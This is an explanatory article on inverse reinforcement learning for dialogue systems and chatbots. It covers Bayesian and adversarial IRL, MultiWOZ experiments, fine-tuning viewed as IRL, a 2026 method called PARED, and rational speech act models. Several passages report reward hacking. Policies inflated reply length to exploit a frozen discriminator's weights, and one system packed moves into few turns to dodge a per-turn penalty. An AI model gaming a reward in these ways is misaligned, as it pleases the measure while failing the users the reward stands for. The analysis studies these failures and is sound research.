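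There are far too many possible rewards to compute this for each, so the algorithm draws a sample by taking random steps. In the version that Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara describe, a reward is a list with one number per state:

1. Start with some list.
2. Propose a neighbouring list, by moving a number up or down by a small fixed amount.
3. Find the best policy under the proposed list, and with it the values Q*.
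4. Compare the posterior probabilities of the two lists. If the proposal is more probable, accept it. If it is, say, half as probable, accept it with probability one half and otherwise keep the old list.
5. Repeat many times and average the lists along the way.

Over a long run, this walk visits each region of possible rewards roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Step 4 uses only the ratio of two posteriors, so the algorithm never has to compute the total over all rewards. Step 3 takes the most computation because it solves a complete reinforcement learning problem at each step of the walk. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL was hard to scale and had only worked in fairly simple settings.

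### Experiments with spoken dialogue systems

Researchers started applying these ideas to dialogue around 2010. El Asri and colleagues credit Paek and Pieraccini with first suggesting, in 2008, that a system could learn a reward from conversations between people and use it to behave like a human operator.

Boularias, Chinaei and Chaib-Draa (2010) took up the suggestion in *Learning the Reward Model of Dialogue POMDPs*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) models a system that can't observe the state directly and has to track how probable each state is. This suits spoken dialogue, where what the user said is always uncertain to the system. Their demonstrations came from a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a hidden human plays the part of the system. According to El Asri and colleagues, the human read only the output of the speech recognition and language-understanding software,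 including its errors, and then chose the system's reply.

IRL can also be applied to the user. Developers of dialogue systems need many conversations for training and testing, and collecting them is expensive, so they often use a simulated user. Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues (2011), in *User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning*, inferred a reward from users' behaviour and had the simulated user pursue it. Earlier simulators aimed mainly to reproduce the overall statistics of a set of dialogues. El Asri and colleagues point out that, unlike these simulators, a simulated user with goals can change its behaviour when the system's strategy changes. Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara raise a problem with the data, which came from people talking to a rule-based system. Users may say strange things to such a system because it has made a mistake, and an observer could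 easily take this for what they wanted to say. Pietquin's (2013) overview, *Inverse reinforcement learning for interactive systems*, adds two uses: sorting users into groups and letting a system and its user adapt to each other.

Chinaei and Chaib-draa (2014), in *Dialogue Strategy Learning in Healthcare*, used 17 recorded dialogues in which people gave spoken commands to an intelligent wheelchair. Nine of the dialogues were with the wheelchair's intended users, and the full set contained 2,853 utterances. The speech recogniser often made mistakes, such as transcribing "turn right a little" as "10 writer little". A statistical model grouped the utterances into 11 intentions, such as stopping or turning left a little, which served as the states. Each reward feature paired an intention's keyword with one of 24 actions.

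The "expert" in this experiment, however, was the optimal policy of Chinaei and Chaib-draa's own model, which carries out whatever the user intends, rather than a person. They showed that IRL could find a reward that reproduces this policy, which is a reasonable test of the algorithm but not evidence about how caregivers talk to people in wheelchairs. They left caregivers' strategies for future work.

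Even in this easy case, the features don't distinguish between two of the intentions. Turning right a little and following the right-hand wall have the same keyword, "right", so the learned reward gives both actions the highest value in both states. Chinaei and Chaib-draa report that the resulting policy still chooses correctly between them, but the reward alone can't explain this because it is identical in the two states.

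### Twelve conversations in a game

Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara's experiment is the most informative of these because it used human experts and reported results for each conversation. Players of their joystick game had been fairly dissatisfied with systems that learned to copy recorded replies, which was one reason to try IRL.

Seven people played the factory characters in 1,250 typed dialogues, with 6,845 turns by the characters and 3,610 by players. The game has twelve different conversations, and the researchers learned a separate reward for each. The state recorded five things:

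- whether anyone had said goodbye
- the last goal the character had mentioned
- the last goal the player had mentioned
- whether the character had just given help or asked about the player's task
- whether the player had asked for help

This gives 32 to 432 states, depending on the number of goals. The character has 6 to 11 possible actions, such as explaining how to achieve a goal, giving help, waiting or leaving.

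When the character waits, the player decides what happens next. Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara estimated the player's responses from counts:

p(s′|s,a) = (N(s,a,s′) + 0.1) / (N(s,a) + 0.1n)

N(s,a) is the number of times the character took action a in state s, N(s,a,s′) is the number of times state s′ followed, and n is the number of state-action pairs in the data. The added 0.1 gives a nonzero probability to responses that no player gave in the data. With only 82 to 115 dialogues for each conversation, many of these estimates must be based on very few examples.

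They used Michini and How's faster variant of Bayesian IRL, which skips states unlike any in the transcripts and gradually concentrates the random steps around the most probable rewards. They set α to 0.85, based on how often the experts agreed with each other. They scored the result by its *policy loss*, the proportion of the experts' recorded choices that differ from the learned policy's. They compared it with two baselines, one that used random rewards and one that rewarded each state according to how often it occurred in the transcripts.

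The policy loss of Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara's method ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, so even in the best conversation the policy disagreed with the experts almost two thirds of the time. They write that the method "consistently outperforms both baselines", but by their own figures it beat both in only 8 of the 12 conversations, and in one of those 8 the lead was 0.79 to 0.80. The other four include the three conversations with the most states.

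Some disagreement is inevitable, because the learned policy always takes the same action in a given state and people don't. In the worked example, the best such policy for the helper asks when the problem is unclear and advises when it is clear. It would disagree with about 15% of the helper's choices, far below 64%. Choosing at random among six actions would give an average loss of 0.83, and the method achieved 0.66 in the conversation with six actions. In a conversation with ten actions, random choice would give 0.90 and the method achieved 0.89.

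The learned characters usually gave help and explained the main goals when players asked. But they often failed to end the conversation, and sometimes repeated an explanation they had already given. They may have repeated themselves partly because the state keeps only the last goal the character mentioned.

Computation time was also a serious limit. The smallest conversation took about three minutes, but the largest took almost seven days, even though Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara halved the number of random steps for it. They had not yet tried the learned characters on players, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone enjoyed or benefited from talking to them.

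### Learning from scores

El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin doubted that systems should learn from human experts, because Wizard of Oz experiments, in which a human plays the system, are expensive and some choices have no expert. For example, the system in their 2012 work had to choose between a neutral, a calm and a dynamic speaking style, and no person could demonstrate which one callers would prefer. In *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (2013), they added that a machine's speech-recognition problems are difficult to reproduce in Wizard of Oz experiments.

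This last objection is strongest for ordinary recordings of people talking to people. An operator who hears well seldom needs to confirm a date, and a machine that copied this habit would book many wrong appointments. The objection is weaker for the experiment by Boularias and colleagues, where the hidden human had to work from the recogniser's output. Unlike copying, IRL can also partly address the problem by keeping the operator's reward but switching to transition probabilities in which mishearing is common. The best policy will then confirm more often. But this works only if the operators faced enough misunderstandings for us to infer from their choices how much a wrong booking matters to them.

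El Asri and colleagues chose to learn from scores instead. Someone gives each whole dialogue a score, and the algorithm finds rewards for the individual steps that add up to it. In the simplest version, each dialogue i has a score vᵢ and a list of feature totals μᵢ, which are the quantities that Abbeel and Ng average. The algorithm chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σ (vᵢ − θ·μᵢ)²

This is linear regression, as in PARADISE, but it produces a reward for each step of the conversation, so a system can learn from a good or bad move before the end. The system doesn't have to behave well in the recorded dialogues, because the information about quality comes from the scores.

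They designed the method for expert judges, but the scores in their 2012 test came from users, who rated 740 calls to a system that booked visits from a telephone technician. After learning from 540 of the calls, the method predicted the scores of the other 200 with an average error of 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. A second method, based on estimating the value of each state, had an average error of 0.31. Both methods greatly overestimated the scores of some calls in which the user accepted a different appointment from the one they had planned. The user thought the call had failed, but the system had recorded a booking and could not distinguish it from the planned one.

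The 2013 work tested whether rewarding each step helps a system learn. Using 600 simulated conversations about restaurants, the researchers trained one policy with a single reward at the end and two with rewards at each step. The first policy scored 0.01 on average and the other two scored 0.06 and 0.13, each with a margin of error of about 0.1, so this is only weak evidence that rewarding each step helps.

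One problem with scores is that two judges may use the same scale differently. El Asri and colleagues mention an alternative by Sugiyama and colleagues, who used the scores only to decide which of two dialogues was better, then looked for a reward that ranks the dialogues in the same order.

*Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) compared learning from scores with learning from demonstrations. The tests used randomly generated decision problems with 100 states, and the demonstrator chose at random in some of those states. With 300 demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng's approach matched the score-based method only if the demonstrator chose optimally in about 60% of states, while a newer IRL algorithm needed about 40%. With 500 demonstrations, the figures rose to 80% and 55%. So scores are most useful when the recorded speakers are not very good, provided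 the scores are reasonably accurate. The simulated scores had random errors of about a tenth of the scale, and the results got worse as the errors grew.

They then applied the method to booking appointments. Real users had rated 1,734 dialogues from 1 to 10 right after each one, and the researchers fitted a model to predict these ratings from dialogue length, speech-recognition problems and task success. They used its predictions to score simulated dialogues and to judge the resulting policies. Compared with a hand-written policy, the learned policy raised the average predicted rating from 8.27 to 8.45 and cut the average length from 6.5 turns to 4.8. But task success, measured by how well the chosen time suited the user and, to a lesser extent, the system, fell from 0.88 to 0.79.

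## How is a reward learned when the conversation is free text?

The characters in the joystick game had at most 11 actions, but a chatbot that writes its own sentences has far more. *Dialogue Generation* (Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2018) trained one with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, which allows about 10⁴³ different ten-word replies.

The algorithms for labelled dialogues can't handle free text. Maximum causal entropy IRL finds the value of a state by summing over every available action, and no computer can sum over 10⁴³ replies. Treating each word as a separate action shortens the sum to 20,000 terms, but requires a separate sum for every possible beginning of a reply. Estimating the other speaker's responses by counting also fails, because hardly any sentence occurs twice in the transcripts. Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara's algorithm solved a new reinforcement learning problem for every candidate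 reward, which was slow even with a few hundred states.

The maximum causal entropy algorithm already provides part of the solution. It adjusts the reward by comparing the transcripts with the current policy's behaviour. This requires only a sample of the policy's replies, which a language model can easily produce. The other part is to improve the policy a little each time the reward changes, instead of solving for the best policy from scratch.

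### Training a discriminator

Ho and Ermon combined these ideas in 2016 in a method called generative adversarial imitation learning. It uses a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability D(s,a) that reply a in state s came from the human transcripts and not from the model. Training goes in rounds:

1. Take a sample of states and human replies from the transcripts.
2. Have the current model write its own replies.
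3. Train the discriminator to tell the two sets apart, by maximising the average of log D over the human replies plus the average of log(1 − D) over the model's replies.
4. Give each of the model's replies a reward that rises with D.
5. Use reinforcement learning to make replies with high rewards more likely.
6. Return to step 2 with the improved model.

The method is called "adversarial" because the model is trained to produce output that the discriminator can't distinguish from the demonstrations, while the discriminator is trained to tell them apart. Ho and Ermon's reward was −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output, and some later versions use log D. Sun and van der Schaar describe a version that adds the two, giving r = log D − log(1 − D).

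For example, the helper who can only ask or advise asks 80% of the time when the problem is unclear. If the model asks only 50% of the time, the best possible discriminator gives a question a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62, of being the helper's, and advice a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. The rewards are then log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for asking and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for advising, so the model learns to ask more. If it overshoots and asks 90% of the time, the reward for asking becomes negative and the reward for advising becomes positive, so it learns to ask less.

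At exactly 80%, the discriminator does no better than chance, and both rewards are zero. The model now imitates the helper well, but the final reward contains no information about what the helper wanted. The method therefore counts as imitation learning, even though it uses a reward during training.

Fu, Luo and Levine changed the discriminator so that a reward would survive the training. Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, give its form as:

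D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here π is the model's own policy, which is known, so the discriminator only has to learn f. Once the model matches the helper, D is one half everywhere, which is possible only if f(s,a) = log π(a|s). That gives asking an f of log 0.8 and advising an f of log 0.2. Under the noisy-rationality formula, log π(a|s) is Q(s,a) − V(s), so f still mixes the immediate reward with the value of what follows. To separate them, Fu and colleagues split f into two functions:

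f = g(s,a) + β h(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the immediate reward, and h is the value of a state. For the helper, V is ln 5 when the problem is unclear and ln 4 when it is clear. If h equals V and there is no discounting, g for asking is ln 0.8 − ln 4 + ln 5 = 0, which is the reward used to build the example. But setting h to zero everywhere and g to log π fits the transcripts just as well, and would make the helper appear to like questions for their own sake. The split therefore separates means from ends only if the modeller also restricts what g can depend on.

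### Helping a simulated tourist

Takanobu and colleagues applied adversarial IRL to MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,483 typed conversations in which one person plays a tourist and another plays a clerk who finds services such as hotels, trains and restaurants. Their system still worked with labelled moves, such as informing the user that a restaurant serves Italian food, but it could combine several moves in one turn. The state recorded the last moves of both sides, everything the user had asked for so far, and the number of matching entries in the database.

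In each round, the system talked to a simulated user, and the algorithm raised f for state-action pairs from the human dialogues and lowered it for pairs from the system's own. The reward for each move was f(s,a) − log π(a|s), which equals log D − log(1 − D) for the discriminator above. Takanobu and colleagues adjusted f directly, however, which they found more stable.

They compared this with the same policy network trained on a hand-written reward of 80 for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn. A dialogue counted as a success if the system gave all the information the user wanted and every booking met the user's requirements. The network succeeded in 59.1% of dialogues with the hand-written reward and 86.5% with the learned one, which also led to about two fewer turns on average. The learned reward did better even though only the hand-written reward used the simulated user's true goal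 to decide what counted as success.

Much of the benefit came from giving the reward at every turn. When Takanobu and colleagues instead gave the sum of the learned rewards at the end of each dialogue, success fell to 76.4%. An earlier system by Liu and Lane, whose discriminator judged only complete dialogues, reached 61.2%. Another system with the hand-written reward learned to avoid the per-turn penalty by packing many moves into about three turns, and succeeded only 28.9% of the time.

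For the human evaluation, three crowdworkers judged each pair of simulated dialogues, which the researchers had turned into English with templates. In 100 pairs comparing the learned reward with the hand-written one on the same network, the majority thought the learned reward had led to greater task success in 59 and the hand-written one in 10, with 31 draws. The workers only read the dialogues, and nobody talked to the system.

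The simulated user in these tests followed hand-written rules. With a different simulator, a neural network trained on data, the system trained with the learned reward had a 19.7% success rate, compared with 18.3% for the hand-written reward. Takanobu and colleagues explain that this simulator often gave unreasonable responses, which may account for the low scores. But the learned reward had a large advantage with only one of the two simulators, and it is hard to know which one real tourists resemble more.

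### Word by word

Li and colleagues worked without the labels. They defined the state as the previous two turns of a conversation plus the words of the reply so far, and the action as the next word. They trained on about 157,000 three-turn dialogues taken from the scripts of more than 600 films.

Chatbots of the time often gave safe answers such as "I don't know", because they were trained to predict likely replies and such answers fit almost any question. Adversarial training could make things worse. An earlier system, SeqGan, used a discriminator that judged whole dialogues, and one of its sample replies is mostly the word "you" repeated. Li and colleagues thought that one judgement per dialogue gave the model too little information about which words to change. Their system, DG-AIRL, used a neural network to give each word its own reward. They also added maximum causal entropy IRL's bonus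 for randomness, so that the model would not give the same reply to everything.

They trained the reward network by minimising

−(average of r over human dialogues) + log(average of exp(r)/q over the model's dialogues)

where r is the total reward of a dialogue and q is the probability that the model would produce it. The second term estimates the impossible sum over all dialogues from a sample. Dividing by q corrects for the model's habits, since a dialogue that the model rarely produces has to stand in for many similar ones missing from the sample.

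In 44% of comparisons, crowdworkers preferred DG-AIRL's replies to those of an otherwise identical network that simply copied the scripts. They preferred the copying network's replies in 27% and had no preference in the rest. When the comparison was with SeqGan, they preferred DG-AIRL in 47% of cases and SeqGan in 28%.

Li and colleagues also built an intermediate system with the randomness bonus but an ordinary discriminator. When workers rated single replies from 0 to 2, SeqGan averaged 0.39, the intermediate system 0.53 and DG-AIRL 0.54. Nearly all of the improvement in these ratings therefore came from the bonus rather than the word-by-word reward, although workers preferred DG-AIRL by 36% to 27% when they compared the two systems directly. They rated 59% of DG-AIRL's replies as unusable. Agreement between workers was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of about 0.23, where 1 is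 perfect agreement), perhaps because two lines from a film are seldom enough to tell what should come next.

### Fine-tuning and preferences as IRL

Modern language models write fluent replies without inverse reinforcement learning. Developers usually start with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example replies. Sun and van der Schaar point out that SFT is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions.

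SFT and adversarial training both bring the model's replies closer to the human ones, but SFT averages over human replies, while adversarial training averages over the model's own. SFT therefore heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to something people write, and adversarial training penalises a model that writes things people wouldn't. Suppose half of the helpers in the transcripts console a bereaved person and the other half offer practical help with the funeral. A model too limited to learn both styles will tend to produce both styles badly after SFT, and to settle on one after adversarial training. A model that could reproduce the human mixture exactly would learn to do so with either method.

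SFT also trains the model only on text that people wrote, while in use the model has to continue its own text. After an early mistake, that text is unlike any in the examples, and further mistakes are more likely. Sun and van der Schaar cite a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues that the number of mistakes from behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the length. Doubling the length of a reply could therefore quadruple the mistakes. If the model practises on its own output and an expert corrects it, mistakes grow only in proportion to length.

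Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that SFT is a special case of an IRL method. Rearranging the noisy-rationality formula gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β V(s′)

so a language model implies a reward for every token, provided one can assign a value V to each piece of text. Wulfmeier and colleagues take V from the same network outputs that determine the token probabilities. In their method, training minimises the average, over the tokens in the examples, of

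c r(s,a)² − log π(a|s)

If c is zero, this is ordinary SFT. A larger c keeps the implied rewards small, which ties the probability of each token to the value of the text that follows. The method needs no discriminator and can work from the examples alone.

They tested it on summaries, school mathematics and translation, but not on dialogue. It did as well as SFT or somewhat better, and its outputs were more varied. When training also included some of the model's own output, the implied rewards contained some information about quality. Their rank correlation with a standard measure of summary quality was 0.64, compared with −0.05 after SFT. The correlation with whether a mathematical answer was correct was only 0.17. They also tried adversarial training, but it had to start from a model already trained with SFT, and they found it very hard to keep stable on the larger of their two families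 of models.

Learning from human comparisons can also be seen as IRL. The usual assumption is that the probability of someone preferring reply A to reply B is

exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

This is the noisy-rationality formula with two actions, applied to a judge choosing between replies. Sun and van der Schaar therefore count reinforcement learning from human feedback as a kind of IRL, although other authors reserve the term for learning from demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar also include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model's probabilities to fit the judge's choices without learning a separate reward. The inferred reward describes the judge's tastes when it is learned from comparisons, and those of the person who wrote the replies when it is learned from demonstrations.

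Comparing dialogues in pairs also avoids the impossible sum, because the formula has only two terms. Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2022), in *[CASPI] Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented Dialogue* used such comparisons to learn a reward for each turn in MultiWOZ. They generated alternative dialogues with partly trained models, scored them with an automatic measure of success and fluency, and looked for rewards whose totals would predict which dialogue in a pair scored higher. In one example, the turn that made the booking got the highest reward, and a closing pleasantry got roughly a tenth as much. But the rewards also reproduced the gaps in the automatic measure. After training on a small amount of data, the system sometimes booked a taxi before finding out where the user was going. Adding a person's judgements of 40 dialogues led raters to find the replies more appropriate,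 though there were only three raters.

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer has a model that writes replies but no separate way to score them. With an explicit reward, the developer can pick the best of several replies before the user sees any, or train the model further on new replies. If the reward is simple enough, the developer can also inspect it. However, training a model hard enough on any learned reward leads to reward hacking.

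### Eight features for two audiences

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built a reward small enough to inspect. Their method, PARED, is adversarial training with a discriminator that never sees the text of a reply. It sees only eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score from 1 to 10
- a harmlessness score from 1 to 10
- five numbers for how much of the reply belongs to each of five topics, which an algorithm finds from the words that tend to occur together
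- the length in tokens

Another language model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, gives the two scores. The discriminator is a logistic regression on the eight features, their squares and the products of every pair, which makes 44 weights and a constant:

D = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b)))

Here z is the list of 44 quantities, w the weights and b the constant. The reward is log D.

This is close to Abbeel and Ng's method of matching averages. Wiliński and colleagues show that the discriminator does no better than guessing if and only if the demonstrations and the model's replies have the same average for each of the 44 quantities. Because these include squares and products, the model has to match how much the features vary and how they are correlated, as well as their averages.

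The demonstrations were answers to 2,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations, half from its helpfulness section and half from its harmlessness section. Each prompt had one answer for an adult and one for a child of about 9 to 13, which gave 4,000 demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues trained one model to serve both audiences, with a label in its instructions naming the audience, but they fitted a separate discriminator for each, so the same feature can count differently for adults and children.

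The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Alibaba. In each round, it wrote four replies to each prompt, the discriminator scored them, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. After a short warm-up, Wiliński and colleagues refitted the discriminator every round, weighting recent replies and the original data equally.

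To compare methods, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, choose between each trained model's replies and those of the original chatbot on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair twice with the order reversed, and they discarded cases where the two judgements disagreed. They ran the same comparison with Gemma 3 4B, another small chatbot. The win rates against each original chatbot were:

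| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed equal weighting without SFT | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then fixed equal weighting | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

The "fixed equal weighting" is a hand-specified reward that averages the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Applying it to Qwen after SFT made the model worse, whereas PARED improved the model from 71.9% to 80.1% for adults and from 85.8% to 91.5% for children.

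The scoring instructions suggest why a simple average can go wrong. Raters must give a refusal 1 or 2 for helpfulness, even when the request is dangerous. If a child asks how to make a weapon, a perfect refusal might get 2 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness, while complete instructions might get 10 and 2. Both replies would have the same average. PARED can learn from the demonstrations that replies to children are almost always harmless and often score low for helpfulness.

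But the fixed weighting clearly beat PARED on Gemma, by 75.9% to 61.8%, so learned weights are not reliably better than the simplest hand-written ones. PARED's effect on Gemma came mainly from replies to children. In another test, which used Qwen, a general adult audience, and different prompts and demonstrations, PARED scored 66.6% after SFT and 71.7% without it, compared with 56.1% for SFT alone. PARED therefore seems to help fairly often, but how much it helps and whether it works better after SFT are unpredictable.

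Using the reward only to choose among replies helped less. Wiliński and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, write 16 replies to each prompt, and the judge preferred the highest-reward reply to a random one 58.2% of the time. They suggest the 16 replies were often too similar for the choice to matter much.

### How replies grew longer

An early version of PARED fitted the discriminator once and kept it frozen. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the Qwen model this way after SFT, its average reply grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Its win rate was 58.1%, compared with 79.0% for SFT alone.

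The cause was visible in the discriminator's weights. The features include length divided by 2,048, and for adults this had a weight of 2.57 and its square a weight of 2.75. These two terms alone multiply the estimated odds that a reply is a demonstration by about ten when its length grows from 574 tokens to 1,480, though the products of length with other features change the exact figure. The discriminator had learned these weights from replies of ordinary length, but its formula let the reward keep rising for longer ones. By the end, the reward no longer measured anything useful, and a randomly chosen demonstration scored higher than a randomly chosen reply from the model only about 8% of the time.

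Refitting fixes this because very long replies soon enter the discriminator's training data, labelled as the model's. Length then no longer helps distinguish demonstrations from the model's replies, so its weight falls. With refitting, the average reply grew from 553 tokens to 648, and the win rate was 85.8%.

Leaving length out of the features worked about as well. Without it, the win rate after SFT was 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with refitting. For the model without SFT, leaving length out seems to have raised the win rate from 72.1% to 84.6%, although these figures come from separate rounds of judging. A developer who sees the danger in the weights could therefore delete the feature. This is an advantage of a small reward, because nobody can delete length from a discriminator that is given the whole text. Wiliński and colleagues mention that in VARL, another recent method,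 discriminators given whole stories also exploited length, and training was more stable when they were given summarised features.

It is less clear why refitted PARED improved on SFT. If the model had learned to resemble the demonstrations more closely, its features should have moved towards theirs. For Qwen without SFT, a measure of the distance between the two sets of features did fall, by about 69%. After SFT, however, the distance started much smaller and roughly tripled during PARED training, even as the win rate rose. Part of the change was in reply length. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have favoured somewhat longer replies, though it can't have favoured ever longer ones, because the 1,480-token replies did so badly.

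### Who wrote the examples?

All of these methods assume that the demonstrations are worth imitating. A discriminator can't test this assumption, because it is trained only to distinguish the demonstrators' replies from the model's. Suppose 10% of the demonstrators' replies contain a false statement, but only 5% of the model's do. A discriminator that can detect false statements will give them a reward of log(0.10/0.05), or about 0.7, and the model will learn to make more of them. If a fault is equally common in both sets of replies, it doesn't affect the reward.

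Screenwriters write film scripts to hold an audience, so their characters often lie, threaten and misunderstand each other. A reward learned from these scripts favours lines that sound like a film, which might suit a game but not a helpline. The MultiWOZ clerks are better models for a booking system, but only 75% of the human dialogues succeeded by Takanobu and colleagues' measure, probably because the people playing tourists sometimes forgot to ask for everything they were supposed to.

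PARED's title refers to imitating humans, but language models wrote the demonstrations, GPT-5.1 in the main experiments and DeepSeek-V3.2 for the general audience. Different models' replies differ in ways unrelated to quality, such as recurring topics and typical length, and Wiliński and colleagues checked whether their discriminators were picking up on such differences. The discriminators ranked a random GPT-5.1 demonstration above a random GPT-OSS-20B reply about 87% of the time. When GPT-5.1 wrote both replies, one with the special instructions for demonstrations and one without, the figure dropped to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. So much of what the discriminators detected was which model had written the reply, and only part of it was the instructed behaviour.

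Inverse-RLignment, an earlier method that Wiliński and colleagues describe, reduces this problem by training the discriminator on outputs from the same model before and after SFT. The discriminator then can't succeed just by detecting a different author. But it can learn only from the changes SFT made to the model, and it still can't detect whether the demonstrations were good.

In PARED, the researchers defined a good reply through their instructions to GPT-5.1, which were to optimise helpfulness and safety, put safety first for children, and refuse a child's request on any even slightly controversial topic. The features then measured helpfulness and harmlessness, and the judge's instructions listed safety, suitability for the audience, helpfulness and clarity. The 85.8% win rate is therefore good evidence that PARED can transfer a written policy from one model to another. It is much weaker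 evidence that children are better off with these replies, since no child, parent or teacher read them. A parent might well think that a 12-year-old asking about puberty deserves a fuller answer than the instructions allowed.

Human demonstrations alone would not be enough to decide what to reward, because someone would still have to choose whom to imitate. Human judges would help more, especially if they were the users themselves. Some researchers instead try to infer a reward from how users react. Others apply IRL to the replies of chatbots that companies have already trained. They aim to describe the chatbot, so the quality of its replies doesn't matter.

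PARED also lacks the older methods' model of what the other person will do next. It scores each reply by itself, so it can reward a question only for resembling what a demonstrator would have written. If callers start arriving with a full written account of their problem, a discriminator trained on the old transcripts will probably keep rewarding questions that nobody needs to ask. Takanobu and colleagues' method can account for what follows a question because its system talks to a user for the whole conversation during training, but that user was a program with hand-written rules.

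## What do a speaker's words, including polite ones, reveal about their goals?

Most of the methods so far need hundreds or thousands of conversations to infer a reward, but people need much less. If a friend tastes a cake and calls it "okay", most listeners suspect at once that the cake is bad and the friend is being nice.

The *rational speech act* framework, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, models this kind of guess mathematically. It treats an utterance as an action that the speaker chooses for its effect on a listener. The listener knows this and infers what would have made the words a sensible choice.

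### Reasoning back from one word

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain the model with a game. A blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on the table. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say one word, "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", to help the listener pick it out.

The model starts with an imaginary *literal listener*, L₀, who only considers whether the word is true:

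L₀(f|u) ∝ P(f) × (1 if u is true of f, otherwise 0)

Here u is the utterance and f is the fact the speaker wants to convey, in this case which object they mean. P(f) is how probable the listener thought each fact was beforehand. On hearing "blue", the literal listener gives each blue object a probability of one half.

The speaker, S₁, chooses words according to how well they would inform this listener:

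S₁(u|f) ∝ exp(α [log L₀(f|u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the cost of an utterance, such as the effort of saying something long, and α sets how strongly the speaker prefers better utterances. With no costs and an α of 1, the probability of each word is proportional to its chance of success. A speaker who means the blue circle can say "circle", which always works, or "blue", which works half the time, so they say "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. A speaker who means the blue square has no word that always works, and says "blue" and "square" equally often.

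Finally, the *pragmatic listener*, L₁, applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

L₁(f|u) ∝ P(f) S₁(u|f)

A speaker says "blue" with probability 1/2 if they mean the square and 1/3 if they mean the circle. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 60%, because someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

The speaker's formula is the noisy-rationality formula from IRL, with words as the actions. In this game, the listener knows the goal, which is to be understood, and infers a fact. If the listener already knows the fact, the same step can infer the goal instead. For each candidate reward R,

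P(R|u,f) ∝ P(R) S(u|f,R)

This is Bayesian IRL with a single recorded action. The model ends with the utterance, so there are no later rewards. The literal listener replaces the transition probabilities, since it describes what will happen if the speaker says u. An observer who is wrong about how the speaker expects to be understood will therefore infer the wrong goal, just as one who is wrong about how often callers hang up will misjudge what a helper values. With only one action as evidence, the inferred goal also depends heavily on the prior P(R).

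### Asking for a flight

Suppose a customer asks a booking assistant for "the JetBlue flight", which is the most expensive of three options. The choice alone doesn't show whether the customer likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights. The wording suggests that the customer likes JetBlue, because someone who mainly wanted an expensive flight would probably have mentioned the price.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses both kinds of evidence. The data came from a game in which pairs of online workers played a customer and an assistant. Each customer had a secret list of preferences, which gave a weight between −1 and 1 to each of eight flight features, such as the airline, the price and the number of stops.

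Each round had three new flights. In the first round, the customer described the one they wanted. After that, the assistant could guess or ask for another description, and the pair earned most by guessing correctly without asking. Customers therefore had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds. The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances, ranging from a bare airline name to long lists of likes and dislikes.

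The model assumes that customers speak partly to get the flight in front of them and partly to explain what they like:

P(u|r) = m P_choice(u|r) + (1 − m) P_describe(u|r)

P_choice is the probability that a customer with preferences r would use these words to pick out the best available flight. P_describe is the probability that the customer would use these words to describe r itself. Lin and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate both probabilities and set m to one half. After each utterance, they used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible set of preferences.

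The test used each estimate of a person's preferences to choose a flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. The combined model chose correctly 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% when using the words only as descriptions and 52.8% when using only the choice of flight. A program given the exact values of three of the eight preference weights, and nothing about the other five, would score about 60%.

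So most of the benefit came from what people said, and adding their choices contributed little more than one percentage point. But the choices became more useful as the game went on. Customers tended to repeat their strongest preferences, while each new flight they wanted was evidence about all eight features, including ones they never mentioned. Customers never clicked on a flight, so the program had to work out from their words which one they meant, and it was right only 74% of the time. Lin and colleagues found that the choices helped more when the rounds where it was wrong were left out.

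These are fairly favourable conditions. The test used the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best. The researchers had also assigned the preferences as random numbers. Real travellers' preferences are easier to guess in some ways, since most like cheap flights, but they may never have decided how much they would pay to avoid a stop.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

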